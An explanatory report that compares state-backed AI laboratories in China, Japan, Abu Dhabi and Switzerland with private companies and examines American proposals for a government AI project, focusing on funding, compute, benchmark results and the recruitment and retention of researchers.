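The laboratory tested Intern-S1-Pro against an Alibaba model and a Moonshot model for its March 2026 report. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B | Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 93.1 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 74.3 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
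| Research with web search (GAIA) | 77.4 | 47.8 | 79.9 |
| Customer support (τ²-Bench) | 80.9 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| Properties of materials (MatBench) | 72.8 | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| Genes and proteins (Biology-Instruction) | 52.5 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

Intern-S1-Pro beat Qwen3-VL on nearly every test, but Alibaba had released that model about six months earlier and had since brought out Qwen3.5. The comparison with Kimi-K2.5 is fairer because the two models appeared within weeks of each other. Kimi-K2.5 was ahead in knowledge, mathematics and especially programming, while Intern-S1-Pro did better at following instructions and locating objects in images.

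Intern-S1-Pro's big advantage was in science, where it beat Kimi on eight of nine tests. This was partly because the laboratory trained it on the dataset that accompanies the Biology-Instruction test, while the companies had probably done nothing similar. Its size and broader training also seem to have helped, since it beat an earlier specialist model trained on the same data by an average of 52 points to 39.

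There is no comparable result for DeepSeek. The only DeepSeek model in the report is DeepSeek-V3, a text model from December 2024, and it appears only in a test on scientific measurements such as heart signals. Intern-S1-Pro scored much higher, but it has a component designed for that kind of data.

The laboratory reported these scores itself, and companies have since released newer models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it claims performs close to the leading closed models, according to Global Times' *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026). The Shanghai laboratory has instead released a small model, Intern-S2-Preview, which it says equals trillion-parameter models on scientific tasks, according to BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*. A state institute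 with limited computing may well be right to specialize, but a nationalized laboratory could not do that and remain at the frontier of general-purpose AI.

### Why companies took the lead

Chips are part of the explanation. The United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had already bought about 10,000 suitable Nvidia chips for its own research. A grant-funded institute would have found it harder to buy so many in advance for an unproven purpose.

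But the controls also hurt companies. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much AI computing as China, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The United States put Zhipu, a company that makes leading Chinese models, on its Entity List two months before it added BAAI in March 2025, and American suppliers need a license to sell to either. Chinese chips are also becoming more common, with 41 percent of the domestic market for AI processors, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Peng Cheng had thousands of Chinese chips in 2021 but did not produce a leading model either.

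Money probably made more difference. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year, which is 17 times the Shanghai science commission's budget. Alibaba can justify the spending because customers rent the computing and pay to use its models, and start-ups can raise money from investors who expect similar revenue. Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise go to research, but it also shows developers where a model fails. An institute with few customers gets little of this income or information.

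Companies also attracted the people. BAAI lost much of the WuDao leadership to start-ups:

- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who led WuDao, is the founder of Zhipu. The company grew out of his university laboratory in 2019, before WuDao began, and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its GLM models have their roots in research that Tsinghua and BAAI did together.
- Yang Zhilin worked on WuDao and held a BAAI award for young scientists. He founded Moonshot in 2023.
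- Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua professor, led one of WuDao's language models and co-founded ModelBest in 2022.
- Huang Wenhao left BAAI for the start-up 01.AI and later joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Not all of these departures were resignations, since Tang and Liu were effectively professors on loan. Joint posts let people keep a university chair, help a state institute and start a company at the same time. This arrangement brought excellent researchers to BAAI cheaply, but gave them no strong reason to stay once investors would fund the same work and let them own part of the result.

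A few people have moved from companies to institutes. Zhou came to Shanghai after working at IBM and JD.com, and Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president since 2024, used to work at the video company Kuaishou. Both went to run an institute, which suggests that institutes can attract managers from industry but is weaker evidence that they could attract its best working researchers.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing, if it lost its best researchers or spent its time reporting to officials. The institutes' experience supports the concern about losing researchers more than the one about reporting. BAAI lost its leading people to companies, but there is little sign that reporting to officials drove them away.

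### The case that the institutes succeeded

Around the end of 2024, MERICS called state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai's the frontrunners in advanced Chinese AI, with excellent resources and world-leading researchers. This was soon out of date as a judgment about who would build the best models, because the private company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025. But the institutes may have helped China in other ways.

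BAAI gave Chinese researchers early practice with very large models in 2021, when few Chinese companies would pay for such experiments. People who had worked on BAAI's WuDao models went on to start Moonshot and ModelBest, and Zhipu's models drew on research done with BAAI. If Beijing's city government aimed to create an industry, losing people to start-ups was a success. There is less reason to credit BAAI for the work of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which built their teams mostly on their own. Zhipu might also have done much the same without BAAI, since it already existed.

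Shanghai AI Laboratory makes its tools widely available. Its *Intern Large Models* describes a full set of open software for developing and running models, along with the models. The laboratory also publishes OpenCompass, which tests models, and MinerU, which extracts text, tables and figures from documents. Its researchers used MinerU to turn scientific papers into about 270 billion tokens of captioned images for Intern-S1-Pro. A company may have little reason to share tools like these with its competitors.

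Institutes might also take risks that companies avoid. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, said at the January 2026 event that Chinese researchers are very good at repeating and improving what others have proven possible, but too few will attempt something new. He gave long-term memory as an example. Zhou's center for unconventional ideas is an attempt to fix this, though it is too early to say whether it works.

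A government could reasonably copy this approach if it wants only a strong national AI industry, but it would find the approach frustrating if it wants to own the best AI model, because the most promising researchers take what they have learned to companies.

### Travel restrictions

The Chinese government has restricted researchers' travel to keep knowledge from leaving the country. Prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies have faced travel limits for years. In 2025 officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose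 people for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer.

By September some founders and executives also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. The accounts of the approval system rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people it covers.

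There are predictions about the effect on recruitment but no good measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return, and that ambitious engineers at home may leave before they become important enough to be put on the list. Both are plausible, and the second would take years to show up in the data. Senior researchers at institutes could already face these limits, so companies may also have lost one advantage over institutes.

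The restrictions could deter recruits like Yao. He returned to China in 2025, when AI researchers at private companies faced mainly warnings and reporting requirements. Someone weighing the same move in late 2026 would have to consider whether they and their family could leave again.

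## State-backed AI programmes in Japan, Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

Other governments have staffed their AI programmes differently from China's institutes. Japan borrowed researchers from its computer companies in the 1980s, Abu Dhabi recruited abroad, and Switzerland relied on its universities. All three built something notable, but some came much closer to the frontier than others.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

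Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build a computer that could reason. Its researchers used logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, one rule might define a grandparent as a parent's parent. Given a list of people and their parents, the computer could then identify the grandparents without further instructions.

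Several rules may apply at each step, so the number of possibilities to check grows quickly. The project planned to check many of them at once on separate processors. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes this combination of logic programming and parallel processing as the basis for a new kind of computer.

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. Companies lent it researchers, who later returned, and a stay of four or five years was considered too long. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) records that ICOT had 90 members in fiscal 1991 and that another 500 people worked on the project at the companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the whole project at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million at the time. That is very roughly $1 billion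 in 2026 money, or about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

The project's management was sensible on paper. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes three stages, each of which ICOT planned in detail only at the end of the previous one. The budget depended on what the researchers had achieved. This arrangement was far more flexible than the FBI's contracts for its case files.

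ICOT and the companies built five models of a "parallel inference machine", with about 1,000 processors in all, along with a programming language and an operating system. The speed of a program for proving mathematical theorems rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and the program solved some open problems in algebra. Other programs compared protein sequences and predicted judgments in criminal cases. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), an outside assessment by a German computer scientist, praised the use of logic to design both machines and software, and the "enormous gains" from parallelism.

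But the main software ran only on the project's own machines, which few others had. Around 1992, companies began selling general-purpose parallel computers for numerical work. These were smaller than ICOT's machines but ran standard software and offered the prospect of more power at a lower cost. Chip makers could also spread the cost of a new processor over a huge number of sales, whereas ICOT's partners were designing processors for a handful of machines.

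MITI paid for two more years of work, mostly so that ICOT could move its software to ordinary computers. The researchers wrote a compiler that translated their programs into C, a standard programming language. The translated programs made about 2 million logical inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from DEC. The software could now benefit from new commercial chips without ICOT having to design its own.

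### Failure or training ground?

A committee that MITI appointed near the end of the project concluded that the results had academic value but that companies could not sell them within a few years. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* is harsher and says the results were ignored at home and abroad. AI later advanced mainly through neural networks, which learn from data and need fast arithmetic more than fast logical inference.

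Defenders of the project say it trained a generation of researchers. Uchida reports that about 30 people from ICOT and its partner companies moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, and that many earned doctorates for their work on the project. If these 30 people were the only benefit, each cost about ¥1.8 billion, or $14 million. The hundreds of engineers who learned parallel programming and stayed in industry may have been worth more to Japan, but their contribution is much harder to measure. Uchida worked at ICOT and was promoting its software, so his account is probably generous.

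Borrowing staff also made the project easy to wind down. ICOT shrank from 90 members to 40 in about two years, and its researchers had employers to return to. A government-led consortium of AI companies would have the same advantage, but as with ICOT, the companies could also call back the people who best understood the work.

The Fifth Generation project was at the frontier of its chosen field. The IPSJ Computer Museum calls its system the world's fastest and largest for processing knowledge. ICOT's staged planning let it change the machines but not the basic commitment to logic programming. Few people wanted the resulting computer, and more money would probably only have made it faster.

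### Abu Dhabi's Falcon models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's technology council. It started writing the software for its Falcon language models in August 2022 and began training them that December. By September 2023 it had released a model with 180 billion parameters, then one of the largest that anyone could download.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Nvidia A100 chips |
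|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 384 |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 384 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4,096 |

Most of the training data came from the public web. TII's team compared data sources using models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which it could train overnight or in a few days. It found that carefully filtered web pages with the duplicates removed could do better than data that included hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers, which developers at the time generally thought a good model needed. The team then collected 5 trillion tokens of English text this way, enough that it never had to repeat any during training.

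TII rented its chips from Amazon, choosing a cheaper version of the A100 with slow connections between machines, and wrote its own software to work around the slow connections. Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at half their theoretical speed and cost $2 an hour each, the final training run cost about $13 million, not counting salaries and experiments.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) called Falcon-180B the best open model and one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. This was the judgment of the model's own developer, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), based on a limited set of tests. Falcon-180B led the main public ranking of open models at its release, but by only about a point over Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with less than a quarter of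 the computation. Smaller open models from companies overtook it within months.

### What money and foreign hiring could not fix

An American state laboratory would have trouble hiring foreigners and securing money, but Abu Dhabi had neither problem. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, so its public bodies routinely employ them. Several of the researchers credited on Falcon came from LightOn, a French AI company that worked with the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) on the training data. Abu Dhabi's state funds hold well over $1 trillion, and TII could rent thousands of chips without waiting for a legislature to approve the budget.

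Abu Dhabi still had difficulty keeping researchers. Three of the Falcon paper's 14 authors, Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, founded the start-up Adaptive ML in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, who led the work on Falcon's web data, went to the AI company Hugging Face and built a similar dataset in more than 1,000 languages. A state that hires experts from abroad gets their skills quickly, but those experts have fewer ties to the country.

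The UAE also depended on American chips. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses to export the most advanced chips to the UAE. The two governments agreed in 2025 on a plan to supply far more of them, but the United States could still restrict exports.

By 2026 TII was concentrating on small models and Arabic, much as the Shanghai laboratory had turned to science. In January it released Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. TII claims that the model equals or beats open models several times its size, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يكشف عن أفضل نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي عالمي*. Computer Weekly's *TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI* reported that TII's Arabic models led a public ranking for the language. In October TII added a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect and two smaller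 models for speech and documents (WAM's *TII launches Falcon-Emirati alongside new Arabic AI models* (2026)).

TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, presents the small models as a deliberate choice. She says in Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that efficiency is critical for using AI in practice. The choice is reasonable for a country that wants AI in its own language, but TII no longer competes to build the best general-purpose model. Abu Dhabi's AI university also develops models, and released a family called K2 Horizon in September 2026. One of them can run on a watch, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

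### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It is fully open, so outsiders can download the finished model, the training code and the means to rebuild the data. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) list a core team of 17 people and three leaders, with several dozen other contributors.

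The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English. Much of it came from the dataset that Penedo had built after leaving Abu Dhabi. The team left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to copy them, even if it had a copy from before the owner objected. It also excluded some words from the learning process during training to keep the models from learning to recite whole passages.

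The larger model ran on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours and performed 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, an average of 32 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. At $2 per chip-hour, the main run would cost about $12 million and the repeat about $18 million.

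Training on Alps went badly at first. A bug in Nvidia's driver slowed some processors unpredictably, another in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines, and the storage system could not supply data fast enough. CSCS engineers worked through these problems with the researchers and the suppliers. They moved the data to faster storage. Because something usually failed every few hours, they also kept spare machines ready and saved the model every 250 steps.

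CSCS also set aside about 6,000 chips, more than half of Alps, for machine learning and let the researchers change the software on them without asking the center's engineers. It could update the rest of Alps for other scientists without disturbing the training run. Frontier's users, by contrast, apply for time once a year. A public computing center can evidently give an AI team the freedom it needs, at least for a few months.

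### How Apertus compared

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus against other open models, including OLMo 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open. Meta released Llama 3.3 about nine months before Apertus, and Alibaba released Qwen3 about four months before.

| Test | Apertus-70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
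| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 48.0 |

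Apertus did best on multilingual tests. It also beat Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language. It was far behind the company models in mathematics and programming, and its science score was only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The team had not yet used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which most of the other developers had used to improve these skills.

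In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative, the universities' joint program, released 16 small versions of Apertus. Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and sound, followed in July. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and that a Basel newsroom runs it on its own computers to search the local parliament's debates. According to Ibrahim's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive.

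The team had begun training Apertus 2.0 by October 2026 and plans to release it in 2027. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. He argues that Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June because of American export controls. The team lacks the feedback that companies get from their customers. Since September, users of an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton have been able to share their chats with the researchers.

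### Money, aims or management?

Training compute is the simplest measure for comparing Falcon and Apertus with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus.

| | Falcon-180B (2023) | Apertus-70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Leading company model | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
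| Company model's computing, relative to the state model's | About 6 times | About 75 times |

Apertus used almost twice as much computing as Falcon but was much further from the frontier, because the leading companies had increased their spending so quickly. Getting as close as Falcon had been would have taken about 80 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $160 million. Switzerland could afford that, but the work would have occupied the whole Alps supercomputer for ten months, leaving nothing for experiments or other scientists. The Swiss government had bought Alps for research of all kinds, so Apertus was limited partly by the government's aims.

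Apertus trailed models of its own size, and money does not explain the gap. More than a year earlier, Meta had trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of parameters, on about as much text. After initial training alone, Llama scored 75.9 on general knowledge and Apertus scored 65.2.

The small models' results suggest that something other than the Swiss team's rules on data and languages explains why the large Apertus model trails Meta's. Apertus-8B used much the same data as the large model and scored 61.6, less than two points behind Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Meta's large model scored 12.5 points higher than its small one, while the large Apertus model gained only 3.6. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between their two models is unusually small. Missing data may reduce the performance of large models more, but it seems at least as likely that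 the team lacked experience with training runs of this size, which Meta had built up over several generations of models. OLMo 2 scored higher on general knowledge with a model less than half as large, which also suggests that Apertus could have done better with its computing.

This kind of inexperience is fixable if the same people can train another large model, and Apertus 2.0 will be a good test of whether the Apertus team has learned from the first. TII's original team had less chance to do this because several members left soon after Falcon-180B.

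Abu Dhabi had the money to try again at a much larger scale, but its state investment company MGX bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI in 2024, while the Technology Innovation Institute built smaller models. A government that mainly wants a return from frontier AI may find buying stakes easier than running a laboratory, though it gives up control.

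## Proposals for a government AI project and how they would staff it

Several American proposals would involve the government more deeply than Abu Dhabi's share purchases do. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the firm Gladstone AI each describe a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller national laboratory that would mainly test models.

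### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doubts that the researchers would become government employees. Instead, he imagines the leading AI companies merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The venture would work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

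A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. A team that small would be easier to staff than a whole laboratory. Even if only a quarter of technical staff could get clearances, a merger of several companies would have enough people to fill it. But the project would need the specific people who know how to plan and carry out the largest training runs, and some of them might be foreign citizens. Researchers who objected to the limits on leaving could also decline to join, unless the merger left them no other laboratory to work for.

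Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would run the project competently. He expects the government to be late and clumsy at first, as it was with the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his early research, and Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner still prefers a government project because he thinks startups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it.

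Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on course by May 2026. His political forecasts had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start the project. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right.

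### Gladstone AI's plan

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, covers hiring, funding and security in much more detail. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data center builders. Most of the sources are anonymous and the published version has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check many of the claims.

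Harris and Harris would probably choose the Energy Department for the project, but it would only supervise the work and monitor security and control of the models, while the AI companies would do the research. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they consulted, including some government officials, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day.

The companies' investors would pay for much of the project and receive part of the profits from any models it could safely sell. The government would pay for security and oversight. Harris and Harris want Congress to fund this share with "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over from one year to the next, so that a continuing resolution would not freeze the work. Private investment would probably also let the companies keep paying market salaries. But the investors would lose money whenever officials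 decided a model was too dangerous to sell.

Harris and Harris believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They want investigators to monitor researchers' communications, inspect their personal phones and laptops, and ask detailed questions about their relatives and travel. They admit this would slow research and frustrate researchers.

They also want to keep foreign talent, partly by greatly expanding Limited Access Authorizations. These do not cover Top Secret work, so the government would probably have to change the rules as well as issue more authorizations. For vetting in general, they recommend private background checks, which they expect to be faster and more thorough than the government's. Faster checks would shorten the wait, but in the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, citizenship caused more than four-fifths of the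 losses. Private checks would keep those people only if the government left their work unclassified.

The researchers would work at new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop. Harris and Harris expect some to refuse to leave San Francisco but suspect that many of the best would come, because they see their work as a calling. This is a guess, though it fits what happened at Los Alamos. At least a few researchers seem to want a bigger role for the government. When Jeremie Harris visited one laboratory, a researcher took him aside and asked him to recommend nationalization.

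The plan also requires new data centers. Several teams were studying whether they could make an existing one secure enough against a hostile state, and their preliminary answer was no. If they are right, a government that took over an AI company would have to either do its most important training runs on existing clusters it did not trust or wait for new ones.

### A national laboratory for testing

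The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The laboratory would test AI models, help write international standards and advise on export controls. It might train small models for experiments but would leave frontier models to companies.

The federation's proposed prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as Commerce's existing cybersecurity FFRDC. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

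That budget is about $186,000 per employee, including offices and equipment. The lowest base salary for technical staff in OpenAI's 2025 visa filings was $200,000. The National AI Laboratory would therefore need a larger budget or a smaller staff. At $500,000 a year per employee, including all expenses, $130 million would pay for 260 people.

Recent federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The sponsoring agency must show that no existing organization can meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days and have a White House office review the plan. It must then choose an operator and sign an agreement that lasts up to five years. The Commerce Department announced its plan for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to the nonprofit MITRE in September 2014. An AI lab set up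 as an FFRDC would do much of its hiring after this setup period. By comparison, Anthropic's staff more than quintupled in 21 months.

The sponsor must also have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation would rely on Commerce's AI testing center, which gets $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026. The center might be able to judge a testing laboratory, but if Commerce sponsored a laboratory that trained frontier models, the same small staff would have to judge risky research investments worth billions of dollars.

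### The 2025 forecasting workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop to estimate how likely a government project was. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy took part, according to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). The specialists' previous employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory.

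The organizers used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first made their own estimates, then saw the others' estimates and reasons under pseudonyms. They also saw data on 35 earlier American technologies. After a discussion they made final estimates, which the organizers averaged without requiring the group to agree.

Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would develop, by the end of 2035, the first AI system that could make leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms and model designs. They then estimated the chance that the government would lead the project, meaning that it would decide when to start and stop development and would get the finished model.

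The average answer was 34 percent, with policy specialists averaging 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. Participants divided the total among five forms of project and gave reasons, some of which concerned staffing.

| Form | Chance | What participants said about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% | It could use expertise from several companies, but their rivalry might get in the way |
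| One private contractor | 9% | It could hire people from the other companies |
| Government laboratory | 4% | It would start far behind the companies, especially in talent |
| Company nationalized during the project | 4% | Many employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | Employees might move to another company or a foreign competitor |

About two-thirds of the total went to the consortium and the contractor, two arrangements that could leave most researchers with their current employers. The estimates cover both whether the government would start a project and whether that project would finish first, so the 4 percent for a government laboratory partly reflects doubts about such a laboratory's ability to finish first. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories lag far behind the companies.

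The 34 percent estimate is rough. The participants' 90 percent intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent on average, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The historical data suggested a higher number, 59 percent if all five groups of technologies counted equally. But none of the 35 technologies came from a company that the government nationalized partway through development, so the data don't show how a takeover would go. There is also little evidence that this kind of forecasting works over a decade. The workshop took place before Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department and President Trump's remarks about buying stakes in AI companies, either of which might have changed the estimates.

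### Allard's argument about coercion

Some workshop participants worried that employees would resign. John Allard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a laboratory would slow down before anyone left. He wrote the essay after the February 2026 dispute.

Allard says that nobody has a reliable recipe for building a leading model. Researchers make expensive bets on incomplete evidence, and the laboratory depends on their willingness to work long hours and solve problems without being told. Officials could not force a researcher to work 80 hours a week, even if they replaced the chief executive. If the government imposed unwelcome work, he expects that researchers would work fewer late nights, communicate more slowly and formally, and do more paperwork to protect people from blame. Officials might not notice,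 because the work would still get done, only later.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment about Anthropic and the Defense Department, whose details he says are invented. The department demands a version of Claude that will do military and surveillance work the existing model refuses. Anthropic loses a legal fight and has to produce the model, which takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

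Investors then lose confidence, and Anthropic struggles to pay for its computing contracts. The government guarantees the contracts in return for board seats. Clearance rules divide the staff, more people leave, and customers move to better products. In the end the government controls a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

### How well each step holds up

The initial slowdown is plausible. American scientists under investigation for ties to China mostly stayed in their jobs, but some published less and others avoided grants. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, however, did not noticeably slow the company. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but an outside review later found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's managers had resisted, so employees who objected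 to the department's demands had little reason to work less for the company. Allard's prediction applies to a laboratory whose managers give in, and there has been no such case.

Whether people would leave would depend on what the government wanted. Alignment researchers might resign over weapons work but welcome a government that imposed stricter safety rules. Ya Libnan reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Even three or four departures from a company of 5,300 people could slow down many of the colleagues who had worked with them.

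Investors have not behaved as Allard's story suggests. About eight months after the dispute, Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. But Allard is right that the company would be vulnerable if investors lost confidence. The same article reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of its computing commitments, which then totaled at least $518 billion. The part it could not cancel comes to roughly $414 billion, about three times the cash and readily accessible investments it held in June.

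A rescue might not give the government control. In 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for about 9.9 percent of its shares but took no board seats. President Trump has suggested he might do something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the government could demand more from a company that was about to miss its payments.

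If the government gained control and classified much of the work, clearance rules would almost certainly divide the staff. Customers' reactions are harder to predict. They might stay as long as the models were good, even if they disliked the owner.

Allard's full scenario requires about six successive steps. If each had a 75 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 18 percent. But a laboratory with fast competitors could lose its lead after the first step alone. The government could avoid most of the later steps by paying the laboratory's bills and leaving the work unclassified, but it would have no equally simple way to restore the researchers' enthusiasm.

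Allard also considers how the government could direct researchers toward a laboratory it favored, either by speeding up their visas or by exempting that laboratory from clearance requirements it imposed on others. He warns that interfering with foreign researchers' right to work could do more damage than seizing computers, because investors in every laboratory would see the risk.

### If AI systems do more of the research

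Allard's own objection to his argument is that laboratories may soon need fewer researchers. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce. If it depended on 15 executives who oversaw AI systems, it would resemble the defense contractors the government has dealt with for decades. The government could wait for that to happen and then take control more easily.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

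METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently investigated Anthropic's pace between August 12 and October 29 by interviewing staff and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index of tests, METR's researchers estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Their overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, although they were very unsure of that share, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

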